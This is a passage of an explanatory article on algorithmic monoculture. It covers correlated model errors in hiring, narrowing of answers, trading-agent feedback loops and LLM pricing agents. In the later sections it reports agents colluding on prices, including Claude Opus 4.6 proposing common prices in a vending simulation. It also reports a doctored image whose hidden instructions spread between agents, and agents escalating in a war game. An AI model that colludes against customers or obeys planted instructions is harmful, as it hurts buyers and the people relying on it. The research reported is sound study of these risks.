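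In this example, the paradox occurs only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 78% and 83%. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own staff. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists whenever two conditions hold:

- **Preference for the first position:** when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either one is worth more on average than the person in second place.
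- **Preference for weaker competition:** the firm that hires second gets a better person on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the firms' own staff. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm would rather use its staff. The algorithm's accuracy is then raised until the firm has no preference. At that point, against a rival using the algorithm, the firm does equally well with the algorithm or its staff. By the second condition, its staff would do better against a rival that also used staff, so both firms would be better off if neither had the algorithm. A slight further improvement makes each firm prefer the algorithm but is too small to make up for that loss.

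The conditions do not always hold. If Ben were worth 8 instead of 2, the firms in the example would do better with a shared ranking even if it were no more accurate than their staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a standard ranking model in which sharing makes no difference. Some of the losses they did find were small. In one case with three candidates, the total was about 4% lower, and in a case with three firms, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

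Later work also suggests modest losses. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly when firms use a shared ranking strategically instead of just following it. For example, a firm that expects every rival to pursue the top-ranked candidate might do better to approach someone else.

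### People whom every system rejects

The average quality of the people hired says little about the people turned away. Outcome homogenisation occurs when the same people receive the same good or bad decision from many separate organisations. The worst case for an applicant is systemic exclusion, which means rejection by all of them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure it:

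homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

The denominator is the share of people that all the systems would fail if their decisions were independent. A score of 1 therefore matches independence, and a higher score means the systems fail the same people more often than independent systems would.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, 20% of the candidates are rejected everywhere. If the companies decided independently, the expected share would be 0.8% (0.2³), so the score is 25 (20 ÷ 0.8). If each company rejects a different two, every candidate is accepted by at least two companies and the score is 0. As with the ten banks,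 an audit of any one company would not reveal the difference.

Toups and colleagues applied this approach to commercial systems that recognise spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of recordings, three speech systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%, a score of about 5. On all eleven datasets, systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some of the excess may come from cases that are hard for any system, a problem that also affects comparisons of language models' errors. But Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labelling the faces that all three expression systems got wrong.

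The systems improved over the three years of data, but mostly for people who could already get a correct result from another system. When one system improved, cases that the other two had failed made up on average only 10% of the errors it fixed, compared with 27% of the errors it could have fixed. Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 errors on one dataset in a year, none of which both competitors had also made.

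Shared components explain part of this pattern. In controlled experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained some models on the same records and others on different records from the same source. The error rates were almost identical, but the models trained on the same records generally made errors on more of the same people. Sharing a general-purpose model had a less consistent effect. Image classifiers built on a shared model had less overlap in their errors than classifiers trained from scratch on one narrow dataset, perhaps because the shared model's broader training kept them from learning that dataset's quirks.

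Human decisions are not independent either. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists' results on a set of skin images were more homogeneous than those of AI models. But the models became more homogeneous on images of darker skin, while the dermatologists did not.

### What happens to job applicants

The best evidence from real hiring concerns pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants by how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company's algorithms recommended against 41.8% of the applications. The paper counts these as rejections because employers received too many applications to review them all.

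Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's actual rejection rate, and found that applicants were rejected everywhere more often than it predicted for every number of applications.

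Being unsuited to any job doesn't seem to explain why some people were rejected everywhere they applied. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, each applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. People could therefore avoid total rejection by applying widely enough, but to bring the risk below 0.1%, an applicant would need to apply to 25 positions of the kind that similar applicants sought, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

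The researchers also examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, which probably used a variety of screening methods. These companies' rejections were close to independent of one another, which the researchers take as a sign that a single vendor caused the excess at pymetrics. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment's designers tried to make the applications equally appealing, so employers had few real differences in quality to agree about.

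Those algorithms were not language models. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with language models by having 20 of them rate 60 real résumés against job descriptions. Each firm in the simulation interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, the share of applicants who get no interview depends on how the firms choose:

| How the 20 firms choose | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
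| Independently at random | about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | about 20% |
| All with the same model | 75% |

The simulation assumes that every firm uses the same job description, which makes agreement more likely. An accountancy firm and a school would want different people even if they used the same model. Exclusion is also not always a mistake. If all 20 firms judged the applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%, which is the same exclusion rate as with one shared model. The exclusion rate measures how much the firms agree, so an investigator needs an independent judgement of the applicants to know whether the firms agree on the right people.

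*Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion. It also notes that studies of individual models disagree even about whether they favour men or women. An applicant who loses at one firm because of a model's bias may gain at another firm whose model has the opposite bias, but not if both firms use the same model.

### Why the number of people hired may stay the same

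Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, argue that monoculture doesn't necessarily leave more people without work and can even help applicants on average. They model a market with a fixed number of jobs and more applicants than jobs. Each firm makes offers to everyone above a cutoff score, which it sets so that its places are exactly filled after some of those people choose other firms.

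When all firms share one estimate of each applicant's ability, an applicant who passes the cutoff at one firm passes at every firm, so everyone who is hired gets their first choice. When firms estimate ability independently, the same number of people are hired, but some may pass at only one firm and have to take whatever it offers.

Firms that share one estimate of each applicant hire less well than firms that make independent estimates. With independent estimates, an applicant gets a job if their highest score is above the cutoff. As the number of firms grows, that score separates strong applicants from weak ones more reliably, so the firms hire almost only the best applicants, even though they don't share what they know. With a shared estimate, a strong applicant has only one chance, and some weaker applicants pass because their estimate is too high. The advantage of independent estimates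 depends on very large errors being rare enough, because if they are common, the highest score mostly reflects luck.

Peng and Garg's result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' because the two simulations hold different things fixed. In the interview simulation, each firm interviews only its top quarter of applicants, so a shared ranking gives the same people 20 interviews each and the rest none. In a job market, each person can accept only one offer, so firms that lose their first choices move further down the list. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job. Applicants who found work got firms they liked better when all the firms used one model. Applying widely also helped less. With a shared model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times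 as likely when firms chose at random.

In the same simulation, firms hired the best people when they used the newest model from each developer, even though those models agreed with one another more than randomly selected models did. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of independence, as it does in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model when the algorithm is accurate enough.

Raghavan, who built that model with Kleinberg, has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the argument from exclusion because, much as Peng and Garg argue, the runner-up at one firm may well be the next firm's first choice. They also argue that a shared algorithm need not leave the same people jobless year after year, since any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. At pymetrics, however, an applicant's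 game results stayed on file for 330 days and counted towards every application in that time.

Their defence is strongest where the number of places is fixed. Where it isn't, a shared mistake can increase the total number of people who go without. If every bank refuses a borrower who could have repaid, another borrower doesn't necessarily gain. Nor does anyone else necessarily gain when a speech system can't understand someone's accent or a medical model misses an illness.

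### How training can narrow a model's answers

Requests for stories, slogans or suggestions have many good answers, and people usually don't say which they want. A model that has only learned to predict text, known as a base model, produces a wide range of answers, some of them poor. Further training towards answers that people prefer makes the model more useful, but it can also make its answers nearly uniform, even when raters only mildly prefer one kind of answer.

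One common form of this training maximises a reward for preferred answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the base model compares time to a river and to a weaver equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the river. In the usual statistical model of such choices, the river's reward is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the river by about 58, so the model gives that answer 98% of the time. The 40% of raters who preferred the weaver would almost never see it. If raters had split evenly, the two answers would have stayed equally common. Developers rarely train all the way to the optimum this calculation assumes, so real models may narrow less.

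*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) measured how further training changes the variety of models' answers by comparing base models with their further-trained versions. The researchers asked eight families of open models for solutions to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each. With some other models included for comparison, this produced 92,800 answers. A language model extracted the key terms, which the researchers sorted into 48 topics. The base models' answers varied most, the further-trained versions' answers varied less, and those of the larger further-trained versions varied least.

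The further training increased mentions of renewable energy the most. The odds of it appearing were about 45 times as high in the larger trained models as in the base models. For example, if a topic appeared in 20% of answers, multiplying its odds by 45 would raise that share to about 92%. Social and political approaches became less common, as did alternative economic systems. Answers about poverty and homelessness narrowed in a similar way, with universal basic income becoming more common and reform of landlords' practices less common.

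Some of this narrowing may be harmless. The prompts asked for, say, the "best" or "most promising" solution, often in one sentence, and renewable energy is a reasonable reply. The trained models also tended to write more concisely, which leaves less room for a second idea. The models did not all narrow in the same direction, either. The open models mentioned nuclear power less often after further training, but four newer models from leading developers mentioned it much more often. Peter and colleagues say that some loss of variety is desirable, for example when training removes toxic answers.

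### How alike different models' answers are

If each model narrowed towards different answers, people could recover the variety by using several models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how far different models converge. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked a chatbot, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and reported on 25 models in detail. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar these lists were on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

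Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even with settings that encourage variety. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, had an average similarity of 0.81 and used several of the same phrases in advertisements for a phone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

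These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers to the same request look when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues compared them with randomly paired answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But two slogans for the same phone case will both mention the phone and sound like advertising even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same request.

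Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, with time as a river and time as a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Only 13.6% mentioned a weaver, fewer than mentioned a sculptor or a pickpocket, and there were many rarer images, such as a candle and a glacier. The river appeared in 90.2% of a set of answers that Jiang's team had shared with them. These results don't support the description of two main groups, but they make the agreement on one favourite look stronger. Time was an unusually strong example of agreement, however, since it produced some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics they tried. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety,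 so users can still get at least some of the missing alternatives by asking for them.

Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. But Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

Shared models can also make people's writing more alike, even though writers can reject or change a model's suggestions. In an early experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), writers with access to AI ideas produced individually better stories, but the stories were more similar to one another. This resembles the conflict in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, since each writer has a good reason to accept help but readers as a group get less variety.

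### When models learn from AI-written text

AI-written text now appears in academic papers, journalism and Wikipedia, where developers may collect it to train new models. Peter and colleagues cite several studies in which training on AI-written text made models' output even less varied, and others in which using AI made people's work more alike. They suggest that the two effects could reinforce each other, but did not test this.

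The river and weaver example shows how such a loop could work. Suppose half of human writers prefer the river and half prefer the weaver, and preference training reduces the weaver to 1.7% of a model's answers. If the next model learned only from those answers and then went through the same preference training, the weaver's share would fall to about 0.03%. After a few more rounds it would almost disappear.

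Human writing slows this down. If half of the training text still comes from people, and they still use both images equally, the weaver's share of the training text never falls below 25%. Each new model would still favour the river heavily in its own answers, but its successor would always have examples of the weaver to learn from. The outcome is worse if people start to write like the models, because then the human half of the text becomes less varied too.

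The main uncertainty is therefore whether people do so. The story experiment suggests that they can when a model offers them ideas directly, but Spiro's small study found no reliable sign that skilled forecasters had absorbed the models' views. Developers can also filter their data or give rare material more weight, so using AI-written text can lead to the loop but doesn't have to.

### Varied methods, similar conclusions

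AI agents that do research could narrow science in the same way if they all chose the same methods. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found little sign of this in one demanding test. They used data from an earlier project in which 73 research teams had each studied whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams had made very different choices about what to measure and how, and had reached different conclusions.

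Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. Codex matched the variety of methods among the human teams. Claude Code exceeded it, trying about 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. None of the agents' statistical models exactly matched one the humans had used.

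The agents' results varied less than Claude Code's range of methods might suggest. Only 4% of Claude Code's estimates showed a statistically significant positive effect, compared with 19% of the human teams' estimates, and a larger share of Claude Code's were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Claude Code may have made better choices, or its many models may have been variations on a few ideas. On one outcome, a combined scale of support for social policy, both agents' results differed from the human teams' in the same direction, apparently because the agents built the scale more uniformly.

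The agents' conclusions also depended on their instructions. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. A widely shared instruction, such as one built into a popular research tool, could therefore make conclusions more alike even if the analyses stayed varied. Alizadeh and colleagues studied one question with unusually well-prepared data, so their results are good evidence that agents need not converge on a single method, but weaker evidence about how agents behave across science.

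### When it is good for answers to be alike

Agreement is an advantage when a question has a correct answer and the model gives it. If a hundred pharmacists ask for the maximum safe dose of a common drug and get different answers, some of them are wrong. Consistency is also part of fairness, since two people with the same claim should get the same decision. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when many decisions come from one algorithm than when they come from dozens of interacting ones.

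A shared algorithm need not contain less information than separate ones. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of a market with 1,000 candidates, firms did best with a shared ranking that averaged all their separate estimates. Independent rankings came a close second, and a shared ranking based on one estimate was further behind. In an ordinary monoculture, where firms all rely on one estimate, they lose the information that the other estimates would have added. But a pooled ranking requires someone to keep producing those estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would always be practical. A firm that can buy the average has less reason to pay for its own estimate.

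Sameness does more harm when nobody yet knows the best answer. Hedden and Raghavan think this may be the most convincing objection to monoculture. They imagine people taking turns choosing between two options, such as two types of job candidate, and always picking the one that has done better so far. If the better option happens to do badly at first, everyone abandons it, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Separate groups that don't see one another's results give it several independent chances. In the simulations, separate groups were consistently better at producing the evidence needed to identify the better option.

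A shared algorithm could try uncertain options on purpose, but its users have little reason to want that. An employer who asks for the best candidate does not want to hire a riskier one so that other employers can learn from the result. Hospitals face a similar conflict. Patients benefit if every hospital gives the same correct dose of a familiar drug, but doctors may learn more slowly about a disease they do not yet understand if every hospital follows the same model's first suggestion.

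## How interacting AI agents can amplify errors

In the studies of correlated errors described earlier, each model answered separately, so one model's mistake did not affect the others. Agents that trade, set prices or exchange messages do affect one another. If a trading agent sells by mistake, the price falls, and some other agents may sell in response. A small error can then grow, even if no other agent would have made it alone.

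### How a falling price can feed on itself

Suppose bad news lowers a share's price by 1%. Some investors use automated sellers, which sell when the price falls in order to limit losses. For each 1% fall, their selling lowers the price by a further g%. The loop runs like this:

1. The news lowers the price by 1%.
2. The automated sellers react to the fall and sell, which lowers the price by another g%.
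3. They react to the second fall and sell again, which lowers the price by g × g%.
4. Each later round is g times the size of the one before.

If g is less than 1, the rounds shrink, and the total fall in per cent is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

The total fall is 2% when g is 0.5 and 10% when g is 0.9. When g is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink, and the price keeps falling until the sellers run out of shares, new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading.

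Widespread use of one AI model can amplify a fall in a share's price. Suppose 20 funds use AI models to trade a share, and their response to each fall causes a further fall g times as large. Each fund that sells into a fall adds 0.05 to g, and each fund that buys subtracts 0.05. If 14 funds sell and six buy, g is 0.4, and an initial 1% fall grows to about 1.7%. If the six buyers switch to the model that the other 14 use, they sell too, so g rises to 1 and the fall no longer dies out by itself.

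The same loop can calm a market. If 15 of the 20 funds buy when the price falls and five sell, g is −0.5, and the price ends only about 0.7% down. The outcome therefore depends on what the agents do in common as well as how alike they are. But if the buying is strong enough to push g below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the price swings more and more widely.

### The flash crash of 2010

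On 6 May 2010, long before language models could trade, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and securities markets, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote that account at length and add their own analysis of trading in the futures market where the crash began.

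At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with buyers already scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Such an algorithm's sales can increase its later sales, because they count towards the volume, as does any trading they provoke. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading, its sales would grow from minute to minute (0.09 × 11.1 = 1). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the same time the day before, but this figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from this feedback.

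At first, fast automated traders and other buyers absorbed the sales. Some bought the futures and sold the shares in the index, which spread the fall to the stock market. Within 13 minutes the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained in the futures market. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Futures prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had nearly returned to their earlier level.

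The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, and few buyers were left to meet them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded that there was no single culprit.

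The fast traders' software apparently didn't malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' purchases were related to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. But the fast traders and the other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, and the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that the fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants.

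An inspector who tested one fast trader's program might therefore have found nothing wrong with it. The fund's algorithm did have a visible weakness, because it ignored price, but the damage this could do depended on how many buyers were left.

### When trading agents receive the same information

Language models can now replace those simpler programs. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jillian Ross and colleagues measured how similarly these models trade, then put them in simulated markets.

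In the first part, seven models each chose trades in 64 scenarios that varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its true value. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario, estimated how strongly each model's trades usually responded to the gap, and treated the rest as "non-corrective" behaviour. For example, a model should buy a share worth $120 that is priced at $100. If it buys less than usual for a gap of that size because analysts are pessimistic, the difference is non-corrective.

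These leftovers were more strongly correlated between more capable models. The result held for both measures of capability, a general test of knowledge and reasoning and users' votes on a site that compares chatbots. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

Averaging more models could not remove the part of the residuals that the models shared, as the variance formula for averages implies. A single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010 however many models were added. The ratio of the two corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.5, so averaging any number of models like these would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

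The link with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they are not independent observations. A weak model that answers erratically will also have a low correlation with every other model, so part of the trend may be due to capable models being more consistent rather than sharing more mistakes. Non-corrective behaviour also may not be a mistake, since trading more cautiously in a volatile market can be sensible.

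In the second part, AI agents traded one share over 100 rounds alongside "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The agents in each market were all copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They saw a noisy estimate of the true value. The price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders. With all three models, the higher the proportion of AI agents among the traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

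The researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments in each round. When the comments were ordinary and pointed in different directions, the agents still did better than the noise traders, and every order they placed pushed the price towards the true value. In the other condition, all eight comments said that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. For example, an agent should buy a share that is worth 120 and costs 100, but an agent that accepted the comments would value it at only about 92 to 96 and sell.

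In markets made up entirely of AI agents, the misleading comments raised the average pricing error to between five and seven times its level with noise traders alone. The Gemini agents still traded in the right direction 68% of the time and the Haiku agents 54%. The Sonnet agents did so only 42% of the time, so they more often pushed the price the wrong way.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions. The researchers ran each condition only five times in the first set of markets and three times in the second. Every AI agent in a market was a copy of the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have been less influenced by the comments. The markets also had no informed outsiders, such as a fund that ignored the commentary and bought the underpriced shares.

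The noise traders are also an odd comparison, because they read nothing and so could not be misled. It would be more useful to compare the agents with human traders, or with simpler programs, that received the same false commentary. The experiment shows that shared misinformation can make agents that usually correct prices distort them instead, but not that these agents are easier to mislead than the traders they would replace.

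### Miscoordination and conflict

Trading losses are one result of failures among AI agents, which Hammond and colleagues divide into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. Conflict arises when agents with different goals leave everyone worse off than necessary. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, as when shops agree to raise prices.

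To illustrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Both models had the goal of clearing the road, and each followed its rules correctly. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training. Similarity between models is usually a concern, but here it would have helped, because two copies of either model would have pulled over to the same side.

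Agents respond to one another's behaviour, so conflict can make a small error escalate. In a test that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents shared a resource such as a lake full of fish. When one agent took too much, others often took more too. The best of 15 models avoided exhausting the resource only 54% of the time. In another experiment, five language models acted for rival countries in a military simulation, and all five escalated at least some of the time, even when peaceful options were available.

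Medical billing could produce a less dramatic version of the same spiral. Ross and colleagues imagine hospitals that use AI to claim as much as the rules allow and insurers that use AI to reject doubtful claims. As hospitals' claims become more aggressive, insurers' agents reject more of them, and hospitals' agents learn to exploit other gaps in the rules. Honest claims could become harder to settle even as both sides' models improve. This is a hypothesis that the researchers did not simulate.

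Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent can pursue its owner's interests more effectively at other people's expense.

### How a network spreads a failure

Errors can also spread when agents pass information along, even if they aren't trading or competing. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, in a different style each time, and asked it ten factual questions about each version. It answered about 96% correctly at first but fewer than 60% after eight rewrites. Accuracy fell by an average of about 6% per rewrite, which an editor checking only one step might miss. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer models would probably lose less accuracy.

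An attacker can deliberately spread an error from agent to agent. In one simulation, a single doctored image contained hidden instructions that made an agent misbehave and pass the image on. The image could spread through a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at every step, reaching a million would take about 20 steps.

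The shape of the network determines how quickly an error spreads and how many chances agents have to stop it. In a chain, the error reaches one agent at a time, and any of them might catch it. If thousands of agents consult the same hub agent, an error from the hub reaches all of them at once. The most critical component isn't always obvious. In a power grid, for example, the line whose failure would do most to bring down the grid need not be the largest or the most heavily loaded.

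Errors can also spread further when the agents are alike. Suppose each affected agent passes a harmful message to four others, and all the agents are copies of one model that the message affects. The number of newly affected agents then quadruples at every step. If the agents are instead divided evenly among five models and the message affects only one of those models, each affected agent passes the problem to 0.8 others on average, and the spread soon stops. Models from different developers share some weaknesses, so real networks probably fall between these two cases.

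### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Collusion also depends on feedback, but the feedback keeps prices high, since each seller charges a high price partly because its rival does. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would do this without instructions to collude in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*.

The researchers had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent received both firms' recent prices, its own firm's sales and profits, and the plans it had written in the previous round. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not tell it that its rival was an AI. The agents could not message each other.

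In this simulated market, the competitive price is 1.47, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The agents consistently settled above the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. They charged more when the instructions stressed profit than when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. With the instructions that stressed profit, they earned close to what a monopolist would.

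The agents typically matched each other's price cuts and increases over several rounds, so a firm that undercut its rival could expect retaliation. A few of their written plans mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. To check whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. When they repeated the main experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level.

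Those agents were nearly identical, which real competitors may not be. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore varied the agents, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise long-term profit, and a short-sighted one to maximise short-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
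| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One language-model agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. So a market in which every firm uses some version of the same model may be less competitive than the different product names suggest.

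In the latest follow-up, *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of model can produce high prices or more competitive ones. They studied a market where two firms sell identical products and the cheaper one wins every customer. Most standard pricing algorithms eventually push prices in such a market close to cost. Language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose one price each round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents instead received a summary and chose a mixture of prices to use for the next 25 rounds.

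When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one sometimes kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. The main comparison changes several features at once, so it doesn't identify which matters most. But it means a regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could miss why prices were high.

### What has happened outside simulations

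The clearest real cases involve older and simpler software. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. For example, if one program always charged 1% less than its rival and the other always charged 25% more, a $50 book would pass $24 million in just over 60 rounds. Nobody had to pay that price, so the error did no serious harm.

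German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, provide evidence of costs to customers. Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that adoption raised margins by 28% in areas with two competing stations and by 9% in areas with competition more generally. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted such algorithms. That pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station set prices more efficiently, but it fits the simulations in which collusion depends on the sellers being similar.

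Companies have recently begun using language models to set real prices. Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Adoption alone is not evidence of collusion, and Keppo and colleagues say these uses are too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

Reports of AI agents fixing prices can leave it unclear whether the events were real or simulated. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives an example from February 2026, when Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked. This happened in Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, so no real customers paid more. It does show that a recent model may collude openly when it can send messages,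 an ability the agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues lacked.

None of these studies documents a real case from 2025 or 2026 in which language-model agents colluded or set off a cascade across a market. The evidence that they can do either comes from simulations, and the real harm on record involved simpler programs.

### When better models make a riskier system

Switching to better models whose errors are more strongly correlated can raise or lower a system's risk. Averaging the models' outputs can't remove the shared part of the error variance, which equals the correlation multiplied by the variance of each model's error. A better model may raise the correlation while lowering the variance. Suppose an old model's errors have a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.3, which leaves a shared variance of 0.012, and a new model doubles the correlation to 0.6. The shared variance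 falls to 0.009 if the new model also cuts the variance of each model's error to 0.015, but rises to 0.018 if it cuts that variance only to 0.03.

Ross and colleagues make the same point in theory, but they report one minimum variance for all seven models together. They found that correlation rises with capability, but they did not show that the shared variance does. Their title says that better models "can" create riskier systems, which the evidence supports better than a general rule that they do.

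In the simulated markets with accurate information, pricing accuracy depended more on how boldly an agent traded than on its general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the lowest capability scores of the three models, but its markets had the smallest pricing error, at about 1.3. Sonnet had the highest scores and the largest error, at about 2.1, because it placed smaller orders for the same gap between price and value. All three models improved on the noise traders. With only three models, we can infer little about the effect of capability in general.

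The pricing experiments also show no simple trend between capability and collusion. Some competence seems necessary for collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked five early models to set prices for a single firm with no rivals, only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. But the far more capable GPT-5.2 earned profits about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, while GPT-4 had come close to the monopoly level with similar instructions. Two models are too few to conclude that further progress reduces collusion, but the comparison is evidence that progress does not always increase it.

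Greater capability makes a market less stable only if the agents make up a large share of it and react in the same way to something false or harmful. Their reactions must also move the market further in the wrong direction, with too few independent participants to counter them. If the agents have accurate information and trade against mispricing, their similarity helps because they all correct the price together.

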